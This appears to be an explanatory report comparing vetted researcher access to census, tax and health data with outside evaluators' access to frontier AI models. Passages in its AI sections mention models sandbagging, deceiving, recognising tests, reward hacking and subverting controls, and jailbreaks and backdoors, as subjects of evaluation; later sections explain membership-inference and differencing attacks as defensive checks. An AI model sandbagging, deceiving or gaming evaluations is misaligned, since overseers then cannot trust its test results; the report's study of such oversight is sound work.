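# Vetted researcher access to data in other fields as a precedent for access to AI models

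## Outside access to AI models and how access regimes can be compared

Under vetted researcher access, the holder of a valuable or sensitive resource, called the custodian, lets approved outsiders study it without handing it over. Statistical offices do this with census and tax records, biobanks with human genomes, national laboratories with supercomputers, and social-media companies, sometimes because the law compels them, with data about their users. Each custodian has an access regime, which is the set of rules, institutions and technology that determines who may study the resource, how, and what they may take away. Artificial intelligence has more recently raised the same problem of access. The companies that build the most capable models keep them closed, and outsiders who want to know how those models work inside depend on terms the companies set.

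A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send text and receive text back through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) attribute this practice to commercial interest and to fear of misuse, which is hard to prevent once a dangerous capability has spread. Keeping the weights private also shuts out people who want to check a developer's safety claims or find out why a model behaves as it does.

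### What each level of access permits

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It chooses each new token by putting the preceding text through many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers are its activations. Gradients, used mainly in training, are numbers that show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's performance on some measure. Weights, activations and gradients together make up the model's internals.

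The shallowest level of access, which researchers call black-box access, lets an outsider send prompts to a model and read its replies. An outsider can send thousands of prompts and count the replies of a given kind to test, for example, whether a model will give a novice usable instructions for a cyberattack. In the public product, a filter may block a reply that the model itself would have given, so evaluators prefer a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse. They also want to read the chain of thought, the working a model writes out before it answers. Even with this access, they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe black-box methods as unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and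 backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

Access to output probabilities goes one step deeper than access to text alone. The model computes a score, or logit, z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities: p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T), where the temperature T sets how random the choice of token will be. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This helps researchers study rare replies. Suppose a model would give one particular harmful reply once in 100,000 attempts. A researcher who sees only text would need to sample about 100,000 replies, on average, to see it once. With access to probabilities, the researcher could feed in the reply and compute its probability directly.

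Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples the researcher chooses. It can help test whether safety training has removed a dangerous ability or has only taught the model not to show it. If a little extra training brings the ability back, it was probably never removed. A more flexible form of fine-tuning lets the researcher supply the loss function, the formula that determines what the training penalises.

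Researchers need access to a model's activations to answer some questions. A model that deliberately does badly on a test (known as sandbagging) can produce the same text as a model that lacks the ability. A researcher who can read the activations may be able to tell the two apart with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether, for example, the model is being honest. Gradients show which changes to an input would most increase the chance of a forbidden reply, which speeds up the search for the model's worst failures.

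Suppose a probe finds a pattern in a model's activations that appears whenever the model deceives. The pattern might cause the deception or merely accompany it. Researchers can find out which by altering the activations, but not by only reading them. In an ablation, they set part of the model to zero or to its average value and check whether the behaviour goes away. In path patching, they copy activations from one input into the model's run on another.

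A researcher who holds the weights can do all of this and anything else they think of later. This access suits questions such as how much work a thief would need to strip the safeguards from a stolen copy, since the thief would not be limited to an API's functions. One researcher whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought that interpretability, the study of how a model's internals produce its behaviour, needed full access to the model's code, though an API might one day be enough. Sharing the weights leaves the custodian with much less control, because it cannot recall a copy the way it can close an API account.

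These levels cannot be strictly ranked. Bucknall and Trager note that a researcher can ablate part of a model without seeing the original values, and can train a probe without viewing the activations that feed it. A developer could therefore run outsiders' experiments on its own machines and return only the results. Their interviewees disagreed about how well this would protect the model's details. One thought researchers could map a model's structure abstractly without learning the actual numbers, while another thought any such service would reveal the number and size of the model's components.

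Access to a model's internals also differs from access to usage data, the records of what people ask a model and what it answers. Usage data can show how many people seek medical advice from a chatbot or how often conversations turn to self-harm. They reveal little about how the model produces a reply, and they expose users. ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on large online platforms, concerns data about a service and its use, not weights or activations.

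### What researchers need and what the EU code requires

In 2023, Bucknall and Trager tried to establish what access safety research needs. They gathered 66 papers, starting from the publications of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited those, and recorded how each team had accessed the models it studied. Internal access was used in 26 of the 37 papers from private firms but only one of the 18 from academics. Of the other 17 academic papers, ten used openly downloadable models, five used APIs and two used a mixture. No paper on interpretability or alignment (making models behave as people intend) relied on an API alone. Because the sample started from the firms' own publications, it will overstate how common internal access is in the field as a whole, but that would hardly explain the gap between firms and universities.

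In twelve interviews, seven researchers, all based mainly in academia, said that the availability of access often determined whether a project went ahead. Eight complained that they lacked information about the models, which can lead to wrong conclusions. One author attributed a model's behaviour to a particular training method, then learned from several credible sources after publication that the developer had not used that method on the model. Researchers who evaluate models needed the least access, because they mostly observe behaviour.

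Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would provide logits, fine-tuning, fuller information about the models, families of related models in different sizes, and continued access to old versions after new ones appear. They also proposed tiered access, with the more sensitive functions open only to the researchers the developer trusts most. Their core list did not include inspection of model internals. Interviewees considered interpretability methods too immature in 2023 for the largest models, but expected internals to matter more for safety testing if the methods improved.

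The EU has since addressed outside access in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign this chapter commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model, unless it is no riskier than one they have already assessed or a proper search finds no suitable evaluator. They must give the evaluators adequate access, including to activations, gradients and logits "as appropriate". They must also allow enough time for testing, and the code sets out 20 business days as an appropriate minimum in most cases.

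After release, signatories also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards, and publish their criteria for choosing evaluators. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and may not normally hold back findings for more than 30 business days. Many of these terms would suit outside researchers, but the developer makes the first judgement about what depth of access is "appropriate".

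In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues tried to define "appropriate" more precisely. They separate three things that evaluators receive (access to the model, information about it, and time) and combine them into three levels. They match each level to one of the standards in the code's definition of the word.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 adds | Access Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Text in and out, chain of thought, helpful-only and mid-training versions, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, sampling settings, output probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, full logits, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to filters |
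| Information | Topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool and run-time settings, detailed test methods | Breakdown of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | No change | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

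Studying activations requires Access Level 3, and Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted such access on a closed model. They think developers could already provide Access Level 2 with safeguards like those other industries use with their auditors. How they match levels to the code is their own interpretation, and they acknowledge that they relied on public accounts of access, which may miss private arrangements. Their subject is also narrower than research in general. An evaluator tests whether a given model has a dangerous capability, usually under a release deadline, while an academic may want to spend two years on a question that doesn't interest the developer.

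*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU's AI Office, which supervises model providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). The office is also working on vetting, which means checking researchers' identity, competence and interests before granting access. The Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) describes a plan to score evaluators on their qualifications and on their freedom from the developer's financial, managerial and operational influence. A public scoring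 system would make it harder for developers to favour evaluators who are sympathetic to them.

### What developers offer in late 2026

Outsiders reach closed models by three main routes, of which researcher programmes are the most widely available. Bucknall and Trager reported in 2023 that OpenAI's programme subsidised use of its API. One doctoral student told them that statistically sound experiments could get expensive without OpenAI credits, and they doubted whether the subsidy lowered the cost enough.

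Government institutes get more access. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation several versions of their safety filters, details of how the safeguards work, and lists of known weaknesses. This access is substantial, but it concerns the defences around a model more than its internals. Testing time can also be short. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a British evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

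The third route, the contracted evaluator, changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched the pledge on 12 September. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that within a week a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such placements. OpenAI then announced that outside groups could assess models during training as well as before launch, though *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company named no partner and set no terms.

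Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three limitations of testing only the finished model, which support the case for working inside the company. First, some of the gravest risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Second, many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Third, models may recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour less informative. Deeper access to the finished model could ease only the third limitation. Addressing the other two requires an outsider to be present earlier and see more of the company.

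OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's protocols cover a secure on-site environment, dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and a period for responsible disclosure before publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to review how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success.

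NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the pilot did not meet the promise. By 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) had reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the work, perhaps too far for Apollo to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo had secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets readers discount a weak finding but does not give Apollo the missing access.

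### The Five Safes

Custodians of confidential data have a common vocabulary for arrangements like these. Felix Ritchie and colleagues at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised the Five Safes around 2003 for their Virtual Microdata Laboratory, a facility for research on detailed records, and published it in 2009, according to Lifebit, a company that sells secure data platforms. Green and Ritchie, in *The present and future of the Five Safes framework*, also date it to 2003 and describe it as the default framework for governing confidential data in many countries and sectors. Its five headings, with definitions drawn from OSR's *The success and potential evolution of the 5 Safes model*, by the UK's statistics regulator, are these:

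- Safe projects: the data owner approves the research as serving the public good.
- Safe people: the researchers have the training and authorisation to use the data safely.
- Safe settings: the work happens in an environment that prevents unauthorised use.
- Safe data: the custodian treats the data to protect confidentiality, for instance by replacing a date of birth with a year.
- Safe outputs: staff screen results before release, so that no table gives away an individual.

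The headings work together, so a custodian that confines researchers to a secure enclave, a controlled computing environment that they cannot freely copy anything from, can leave more detail in the data. The place of the project heading is less settled. Ritchie and Tava, in *‘Five Safes’ or ‘One Plus Four Safes’?*, consider whether a project's purpose stands apart from the other four headings.

Culnane, Rubinstein and Watts argue in *Not fit for purpose* (2020) that the scheme is fundamentally flawed. They object that it has no connection to existing legal protections and uses the word "safe" without giving anyone a reason to prefer strong technical measures over weak ones. They add that it treats disclosure risk, the chance that a released result reveals protected information, as fixed, so nobody has to reassess it. In comments on an Australian data-sharing proposal, Culnane and Rubinstein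 raised the case of an accredited organisation that dishonestly passes data on or uses them for another purpose, which accreditation alone would not prevent.

*The present and future of the Five Safes framework* cites the critique. In it, Green and Ritchie accept that wide use has exposed limitations as well as advantages, and they treat the framework as something that has changed and can change further. The framework's purpose offers a stronger defence. Ritchie and Tava present the five headings as planning topics, each with questions to answer, and using them does not imply that any particular answer is good enough. This answers only part of the criticism, because a custodian can still address all five headings with weak measures and call the result safe. The complaint about time also stands. For example, OpenAI was already showing outsiders the probabilities of output tokens when researchers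 showed in 2024 that such numbers can reveal a model's hidden dimensions, as Charnock and colleagues recount.

### Six questions for any access regime

The Five Safes describe controls on research that goes ahead. They don't cover who bears the cost or what happens to applicants the custodian rejects, and both matter a great deal when the custodian is a company with an interest in the findings. Six broader questions make it possible to compare access at a census office with access at a supercomputing centre or an AI developer.

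Access regimes can be compared by what the custodian protects and from whom. A statistical office protects the people in its records from being identified. An AI developer protects its weights from thieves, its methods from competitors and the public from misuse of its models, and a safeguard against one of these threats may not protect against the others.

The body that decides on an application may be the custodian, an independent panel or a regulator. In OpenAI's pilot, the company under assessment also signs the agreements that determine what its assessors can see.

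Access regimes can be compared by where researchers work. Researchers may use their own computers, connect remotely to an enclave or sit in a supervised room, and each option strikes a different balance between convenience and control.

Access regimes can be compared by what they let researchers take out. Output checking, the review of each item before its release, is simple for a small table and much harder for a file of activations or a trained model. The comparison should also include publication rules, since a custodian that can delay a paper indefinitely controls the findings as well as the data.

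Researchers pay the API fees, and developers pay for the staff time that security and supervision require. Either cost can restrict access to a few well-funded groups, even if no one is formally refused.

Access regimes can be compared by what happens after a breach or a refusal. Penalties deter only if someone detects the breach, and they cannot undo a leak of model weights. A refused applicant may have a right of appeal, or may only be able to complain publicly.

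## US Federal Statistical Research Data Centers

The Federal Statistical Research Data Centers (FSRDCs) are secure rooms where approved outside researchers work with confidential US government records. The Census Bureau manages them at more than 30 sites with partner institutions, many of them universities. The records are microdata, meaning each row describes a single person, household or firm. They come from censuses, surveys, files that link workers to their employers, and tax information that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives the Bureau.

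To see how the rules work, suppose an economist wants to know what happens to wages at neighbouring firms after a large factory closes. Published tables give average wages by county, but an average can fall because firms cut pay or because well-paid workers leave. To separate the two, she needs records of individual firms and workers.

### The application

Researchers once faced different forms and rules at nearly every statistical agency. *One Front Door, Years in the Making* (Garnier, 2026) traces the solution to the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, which required federal statistical agencies to adopt one application, common criteria, deadlines, public reporting and a way to appeal a refusal. The resulting Standard Application Process opened in December 2022, and its portal moved to a new government site in June 2026.

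The economist starts with the portal's catalogue of 1,564 confidential datasets. A typical entry gives the years covered, the smallest geographic area, the sensitivity tier, any fees and whether foreign citizens may apply. She fills in one form, and each agency whose data she wants reviews it. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), which runs the portal, an agency that turns her down has to mark which of the standard criteria she failed to meet.

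Researchers submitted 317 applications in 2025 and 1,191 since the launch, according to NCSES's *Standard Application Process Annual Report for 2025* (2026). These counts exclude withdrawn applications, including those that lapse after six months of inactivity, so they do not show how many people gave up. Average review times, in calendar days, were as follows.

| Who must approve | 2025 average | Average since launch | Limit |
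|---|---|---|---|
| One agency | 53 | 75 | 84 |
| Several agencies | 129 | 115 | 168 |
| Someone outside the process, such as a state government | Not given | 196 | None |

The approval rate across all agencies was 76% in September 2024, according to slides published by the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM). The same slides show 450 applications in 2023 and 372 in 2024 by early September, so the 317 in all of 2025 are a clear drop, even allowing for small differences in how the two sources count.

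Much of the drop is probably due to pauses at four agencies. The National Center for Education Statistics stopped reviewing applications in March 2025 for lack of staff, though it kept checking the output of existing projects. The IRS's Statistics of Income Division accepts applications only in June, but it skipped that window because a freeze on personnel work prevented it from bringing in new researchers. Projects it had approved in 2024 could not start either. The Center for Behavioral Health Statistics and Quality, also short of staff, paused reviews for its drug-use survey in June and planned to resume in mid-January 2026.

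The Bureau of Labor Statistics restricted access the most. Citing limited resources, it closed all but six of its datasets in July and cancelled pending and ongoing projects that used the closed ones. The only exception was ongoing work on a census of fatal workplace injuries, which could continue until June 2026.

Up to September 2024, these four agencies had received 481 of the 858 applications that FCSM breaks down by agency, or 56%. The pauses therefore affected the agencies that received most applications, although the Bureau of Labor Statistics kept open six datasets that account for about 80% of its own. NCSES acknowledges that the pauses pushed some reviews past their time limits, though the average review times stayed within them. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees the process, had the agencies notify applicants and report back to it regularly. Under the policy,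 it should work with an agency that falls out of compliance, but an agency with no staff free to read applications is unlikely to meet a deadline.

### Becoming temporary staff

Title 13 of the US Code makes it illegal to disclose what people and firms tell the Census Bureau. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* explains that the law lets the Bureau use temporary staff, including employees of private organisations, if they swear to observe the same confidentiality. Because Congress did not write a general exception for researchers, an outside economist gets access to the data by legally becoming one of these staff, who help the Bureau do its work.

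A researcher needs Special Sworn Status to work in the data centers. She can apply only after the Census Bureau has approved her project, and she must have lived in the United States for at least three of the past five years, which excludes most researchers based abroad. The Bureau also runs a background check. In *The Researcher Handbook* (2026), it warns that she faces the same penalties as its employees for disclosing confidential information: a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. Her duty of secrecy lasts for life. She must report even a suspected breach immediately, and must renew her status and repeat the security training every year. The training covers tax records even if her project uses none, because she might see some by accident in the laboratory.

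The economist's project has to benefit the Bureau because the Bureau swears people in to help with its own work. It tells researchers that nobody has a right to the appointment. A researcher can appeal a refused data request under the 2018 act, but the Bureau still decides whom to swear in. The economist might promise to test how well the Bureau's business files record factory closures, or to improve the way it links firms over time. She reports on these benefits each year. Before the Bureau releases her final results, she must certify what she delivered, and she must also give it at least one technical report detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the work.

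The benefit requirement gives the Bureau, as custodian of the data, a say in which questions researchers can study. A project that did nothing for the Bureau's data programmes would not qualify, however great its scientific interest. But the benefits concern the quality of the data, so the Bureau can gain a better business register from a study of wages whatever the study finds.

### Inside the laboratory

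Each researcher swipes in with a badge, even when following a colleague through the door, and may not admit another researcher who has forgotten theirs. Security cameras and an on-site administrator monitor the room, according to the Census Bureau's *FSRDC Researcher Experience and Resources*. The researcher works at a thin client, a computer without a hard drive that displays a session running on the Bureau's servers. No census or tax files are kept on site, so stealing the computers would not yield any data files. The network has no connection to the internet or to email, and the Bureau bans laptops, tablets and USB drives.

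A researcher may keep her phone with her and listen to downloaded music, but she may not call, text, browse or stream. Because the phone has a camera, the Census Bureau relies on her oath and on surveillance as well as on the isolated network. In Five Safes terms, the strict setting and sworn researchers allow the Bureau to leave the data detailed.

A researcher can't load files herself. Census Bureau staff would transfer a public list of factory closures for her, for example, but if her proposal didn't name the list, she would first have to explain why the project needs it. A new question or another Census dataset requires an expansion of the project's scope, which the Bureau rarely grants, and never more than twice. The Bureau also refuses to release results outside the approved scope, and casual browsing of the records is illegal.

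The secrecy rules also cover conversation. The economist may not tell her co-author over lunch that an effect was positive, even though the co-author is also sworn in. If they work at different centres, they can use a chat program inside the secure system or call from one laboratory to the other. They should avoid saying uncleared numbers on the phone, so the official advice is to open the same document and refer to a position in it, such as column 2, row 5.

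Some researchers can work from home. The Census Bureau's *Secure Remote Access for FSRDC Research* requires newcomers to start their first project in a laboratory. After that they may apply to use one designated workspace in their own home, which the administrator inspects by video at least once a year. A researcher who moves house loses remote access until the Bureau approves the new workspace. Every dataset in the project must also be eligible, so a project with even one ineligible dataset must be done entirely in the laboratory. The Bureau allows remote work on most of its own data, including data mixed with tax records, but six partner agencies do not allow it on theirs, among them the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the National Center for Health Statistics.

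### Clearing the results

After some months, the economist has a table she wants to show at a conference. She cannot take it out of the center, copy it by hand or email it to herself from memory. Every table, graph, program and note must pass a review first. The FSRDC's *Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) lists the steps.

She first creates a dated folder with two parts, one for only the files she wants to release and one for evidence that they are safe to release. The evidence includes a memo describing the results and the samples behind them, unrounded counts of the people or firms that contribute to each number, the programs she used, and the output of a tool that checks her rounding. The project's lead researcher has to agree to the request.

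The centre's administrator checks that the folder is complete and looks for risks. If satisfied, the administrator passes it to a disclosure avoidance officer at Census headquarters, who makes the final decision in most cases. The officer sends harder requests to the Disclosure Review Board, which writes the rules and meets on Mondays. Requests that involve small samples or unusual formats, or that are very large, often go to the board. Its members know statistics but come from varied backgrounds, so the economist must explain plainly what she wants to release and why she needs it. They may suggest a safer way to make the same point. Once the officer or the board approves, the Bureau emails her the files.

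Under the 2024 procedures, researchers should allow at least eight weeks for ordinary results, from the day the officer receives them. By February 2026 the Census Bureau had cut this minimum to six weeks. Code takes about one week, although the large packages that journals want for replication can take several weeks.

Code passes review faster because it should contain no data. Reviewers look for places where data have slipped in. A line that selects people with incomes above $100,000 is usually acceptable, since anyone might choose that number, but a cut-off of $104,326 looks as if the researcher took it from the records. A line that singles out one county could reveal that the survey covered that county, which is confidential for many surveys.

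For a quick answer, the economist can ask to release only the direction of each effect and whether it is statistically significant. This review also takes about a week. She could then tell the conference that closures lower wages nearby, but not by how much. Even the phrase "the results are similar" would require the full review, because it indicates something about the size of the numbers.

### Minimum counts and rounding

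Each released number must be calculated from a group of people, households or firms large enough to hide its members. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Methods* (2023) sets the minimum group size at three. For tax data, the minimum rises as the area gets smaller, from three firms for a national figure to 10 for a state, 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code.

Researchers must also round their results. The Bureau allows four significant digits for averages and model results, so 2.34567 becomes 2.346. Researchers may report a count of people or firms below 15 only as "fewer than 15". They round counts from 15 to 99 to the nearest 10, counts up to 999 to the nearest 50, and counts up to 9,999 to the nearest 100. A median is normally the value for one actual person, so researchers replace it with the average for at least 11 people around the middle.

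Business data need a further test because one company can dominate a total. Let X be the total for a group of firms, and let x₁ and x₂ be the two largest contributions. For data from 1992 onwards, the total passes if

X − x₁ − x₂ ≥ (p/100) × x₁.

Suppose three firms have sales of $900 million, $90 million and $5 million, a total of $995 million. The second firm can subtract its own sales from the total and learn that the largest firm sold at most $905 million, which is less than 1% above the true figure. If p were 10, the third firm would need sales of at least $90 million to make that estimate imprecise enough. It has only $5 million, so the total fails even though it meets the minimum of three firms. The Bureau keeps the real value of p secret and treats revealing it as a disclosure.

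### When two safe tables reveal one person

A table can pass all these tests and still reveal confidential information when combined with another table. Suppose a file of incomes covers all 41 harpsichord makers in the country, and a researcher wants to publish the average income of the whole group and the average for those under 65.

| Group | People | Average income | Total income |
|---|---|---|---|
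| All harpsichord makers | 41 | $62,000 | $2,542,000 |
| Those under 65 | 40 | $60,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Difference | 1 | $142,000 | $142,000 |

Neither average reveals anyone's income by itself, but subtracting the second total from the first gives the exact income of the only harpsichord maker aged 65 or older. Anyone in the trade would know who that is.

Rounding gives limited protection. Both published counts would be 40, which hides the one-person difference between the groups. But a reader who knows from the trade that there are 41 makers, one of them 65 or older, could still calculate the missing income to within about $400 at most, because the averages are accurate to within $5. Even a reader who knew only that the groups differed by one person could place the missing income between roughly $132,000 and $148,000.

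The Bureau deals with this by treating the difference between two groups as a group itself, called an implicit sample. If a researcher asks to release the same statistic for a group and for part of that group, the people left over have to pass the usual tests. Here only one person is left over and the minimum is three, so the request fails. Researchers must check for implicit samples within a request, between a new request and their earlier ones, and against other published data.

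Suppose the economist publishes results for 3,000 firms and then discovers that two of them don't belong in the sample. If she releases the same results for the remaining 2,998, the two discarded firms become an implicit sample that is too small. The Bureau therefore advises researchers to settle on their samples before publishing results.

### The running tally

Subtraction is the simplest case of a more general problem. Each published statistic rules out some possible versions of the hidden records, and after enough releases a computer may be able to work out individual records. The Bureau calls this a database reconstruction attack. Checking each table separately cannot prevent it, because the attack combines statistics from many tables.

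A disclosure officer at the Bureau can approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same sample or closely related ones, counted across all requests so far. The sample must also include at least 30 people or firms for each estimate. A request that doesn't meet both conditions goes to the board, which may still approve it.

If the economist's sample has 3,000 firms, the 30-to-1 rule lets her release 100 estimates before the board becomes involved. A coefficient, which is a statistical model's estimate of one factor's effect, counts as one estimate together with its margin of error. A table with 20 coefficients and the sample size uses 21. If she finds a coding error and releases corrected coefficients, she uses another 20, because the old ones remain public. A smooth curve plotted at 40 points uses 40 more. She has now used 81 of her 100, and a journal's referees may still ask for extra tests. Results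 that give only direction and significance generally don't count, so they are useful for side checks.

Each project team keeps its own tally on a shared spreadsheet. This is probably the weakest part of the system, because the risk builds up across everyone who uses the same records. The Census Bureau concedes that a researcher may be unable to know everything that others have released from a sample, and asks researchers to at least track their own work. The counting also requires identifying whose records went into each number. A checker can do this for a table or a coefficient, but not for the many parameters of a trained machine-learning model.

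The economist's comparison of counties creates another difficulty. Estimates that reveal something about an area with fewer people than the least populous state carry a high disclosure risk. The Bureau often requires noise injection (adding random amounts to the results) for these estimates, and the board must approve the method in each case.

It is unclear how long this will remain possible. On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Census Bureau's parent department, banned noise in its statistical products, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*. The ban includes differential privacy, which adds noise in a way that mathematically limits what anyone can learn about one person. The department prefers coarsening, such as rounding or merging small areas. In 2023 the Census Bureau had told researchers that it was moving towards mathematically proven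 methods, so the order reverses its direction.

The Association of Public Data Users (APDU, 2026) objects that the only remaining way to protect people is to publish less, and it expects neighbourhoods and rural communities to lose the most detail. The order may not cover outside researchers, because the Bureau does not regard their papers as its own official products. If the order does cover them, the economist might have to merge counties into larger areas and be unable to measure the local effect she is studying.

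### Publication and who benefits

The economist's paper must state that the views are her own and list the approval number of each release it draws on. The Bureau's approval of a result confirms only that it meets disclosure requirements. Reviewers also check that the work stays within the approved project, but under the rules they do not judge her conclusions. She must give the Bureau a copy of the paper for its working-paper series. If referees want more analysis after the project has ended, she can ask to reopen it, at most twice and for up to a year each time.

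Although the system is slow and demanding, it has changed what economists study. Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023), in *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, used the centres' gradual spread across the country to estimate their effect. They found that the centres increased the use of confidential data and helped applied researchers publish more policy-relevant articles in leading journals. They also found that the centres led some researchers who never used the data themselves to take up related topics and similar methods. The estimate depends on where centres open, which is not random. The economist Randy Walsh campaigned for eight years before Pittsburgh's centre opened in April 2026, according to the Miami Herald's *How federal confidential data contribute to the 'public good'*. Universities that make such an effort may already be strong in this kind of research, or about to become so.

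Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero found in *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* that papers using confidential Census data were 50% more likely to appear in one of the five leading economics journals than other papers by the same author, and had 28% more citations. These benefits are unevenly spread, because most of the users were established researchers at prestigious institutions.

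The rules may partly explain this. Researchers must belong to a partner institution or make other arrangements, such as paying for a seat, and fees vary by centre. Someone at a small college far from any centre must also travel to begin a first project, since remote access comes only later. A young researcher who needs to publish within two years may reasonably choose a dataset she can download the same day.

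## Checking trained models before they leave a secure data environment

A researcher who trains a machine-learning model on confidential records may want to take the model away so that a hospital can use it or other scientists can check it. The Census Bureau's minimum counts don't help much with this, because each training record may have slightly changed every one of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that existing guidelines for trusted research environments (TREs), the usual British name for secure enclaves, did not satisfactorily cover trained models. In *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022) point out that if a TRE refuses to release any models, other scientists can't reproduce the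 results.

### How a model reveals its training data

Some models contain training records in readable form. A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up the most similar training records, so its file has to include them. A support vector machine usually keeps the records closest to the boundary between categories. Anyone who receives such a model can read those records.

A decision tree can leak patient data less obviously. It sorts patients through a series of questions, such as whether they are over 80 and whether they have diabetes, until each patient reaches a final group, or leaf, that gives the prediction. In scikit-learn, a widely used software library, the default settings allow a leaf with only one person in it. A leaf for women over 90 with a rare blood disease might record what happened to the hospital's only such patient. Such a leaf is in effect a table cell with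 a count of one, and a minimum leaf size guards against it much as a minimum cell count does in a table.

Neural networks do not normally store readable records, but they may behave differently on the records they learned from. A network might give a 99% probability to the true outcome for a patient in its training data, but only 80% for a similar patient outside it. Such a gap is typical of overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. But a model without a visible gap may still leak information about its training data. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (Nemecek, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work proving that overfitting is sufficient, but not necessary, to make an attack possible.

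Membership inference uses these differences to test whether a given record was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself. If a model's training records all came from an HIV clinic, showing that someone's record was among them reveals a diagnosis. One of the best current methods, the likelihood ratio attack, compares two explanations of the model's loss on the record, where the loss measures how far the prediction was from the truth:

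Λ = p(loss | record in training data) / p(loss | record not in training data).

The tester estimates the two probabilities by training reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checking which group the real model more closely resembles. A ratio well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data.

Researchers often summarise such an attack by its AUC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen training record than to a randomly chosen outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Smith and colleagues object that such averages are a poor guide to the risk to individuals. An attack might identify 20 of 10,000 training records with certainty and guess on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.002 × 1 + 0.998 × 0.5 = 0.501, which looks harmless, yet the custodian would have broken its promise to 20 people. Checkers therefore also need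 to know how many records an attack can identify with almost no false alarms.

In attribute inference, an attacker who already has most of a person's record uses the model to work out a missing value, such as a diagnosis. The test that Smith and colleagues built tries every possible value and records the model's confidence in its prediction for each. If a single value gives the highest confidence, and that confidence passes a set threshold, the test picks that value. Otherwise it reports "don't know". For a quantity such as income or weight, the test looks for a single unbroken range of values, which must lie within 10% of the true value to count as correct.

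A correct guess does not prove a leak. A model that has learned that smoking causes lung cancer will help anyone guess that a lung cancer patient smoked, whether or not that patient was in the data. The test therefore compares training records with outside records:

attribute risk ratio = share of training records guessed correctly / share of outside records guessed correctly.

If the attack recovers smoking status for 24% of training records and 16% of records outside the training data, the ratio is 1.5. Any ratio above 1 counts as a leak, because the model reveals more about the people it was trained on than about everyone else.

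### GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML

British researchers began to turn these attacks into a routine check in 2022. GRAIMATTER, a project of about eight months led from the University of Dundee, brought together computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and two public and patient advocates. That September, Jefferson, Liley and colleagues published draft recommendations for TREs in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper*, along with a prototype set of simulated attacks. They warned that TREs had no mature controls for trained models and that it was unreasonable to expect every TRE to know all the risks. They also said many of their recommendations still needed testing in practice.

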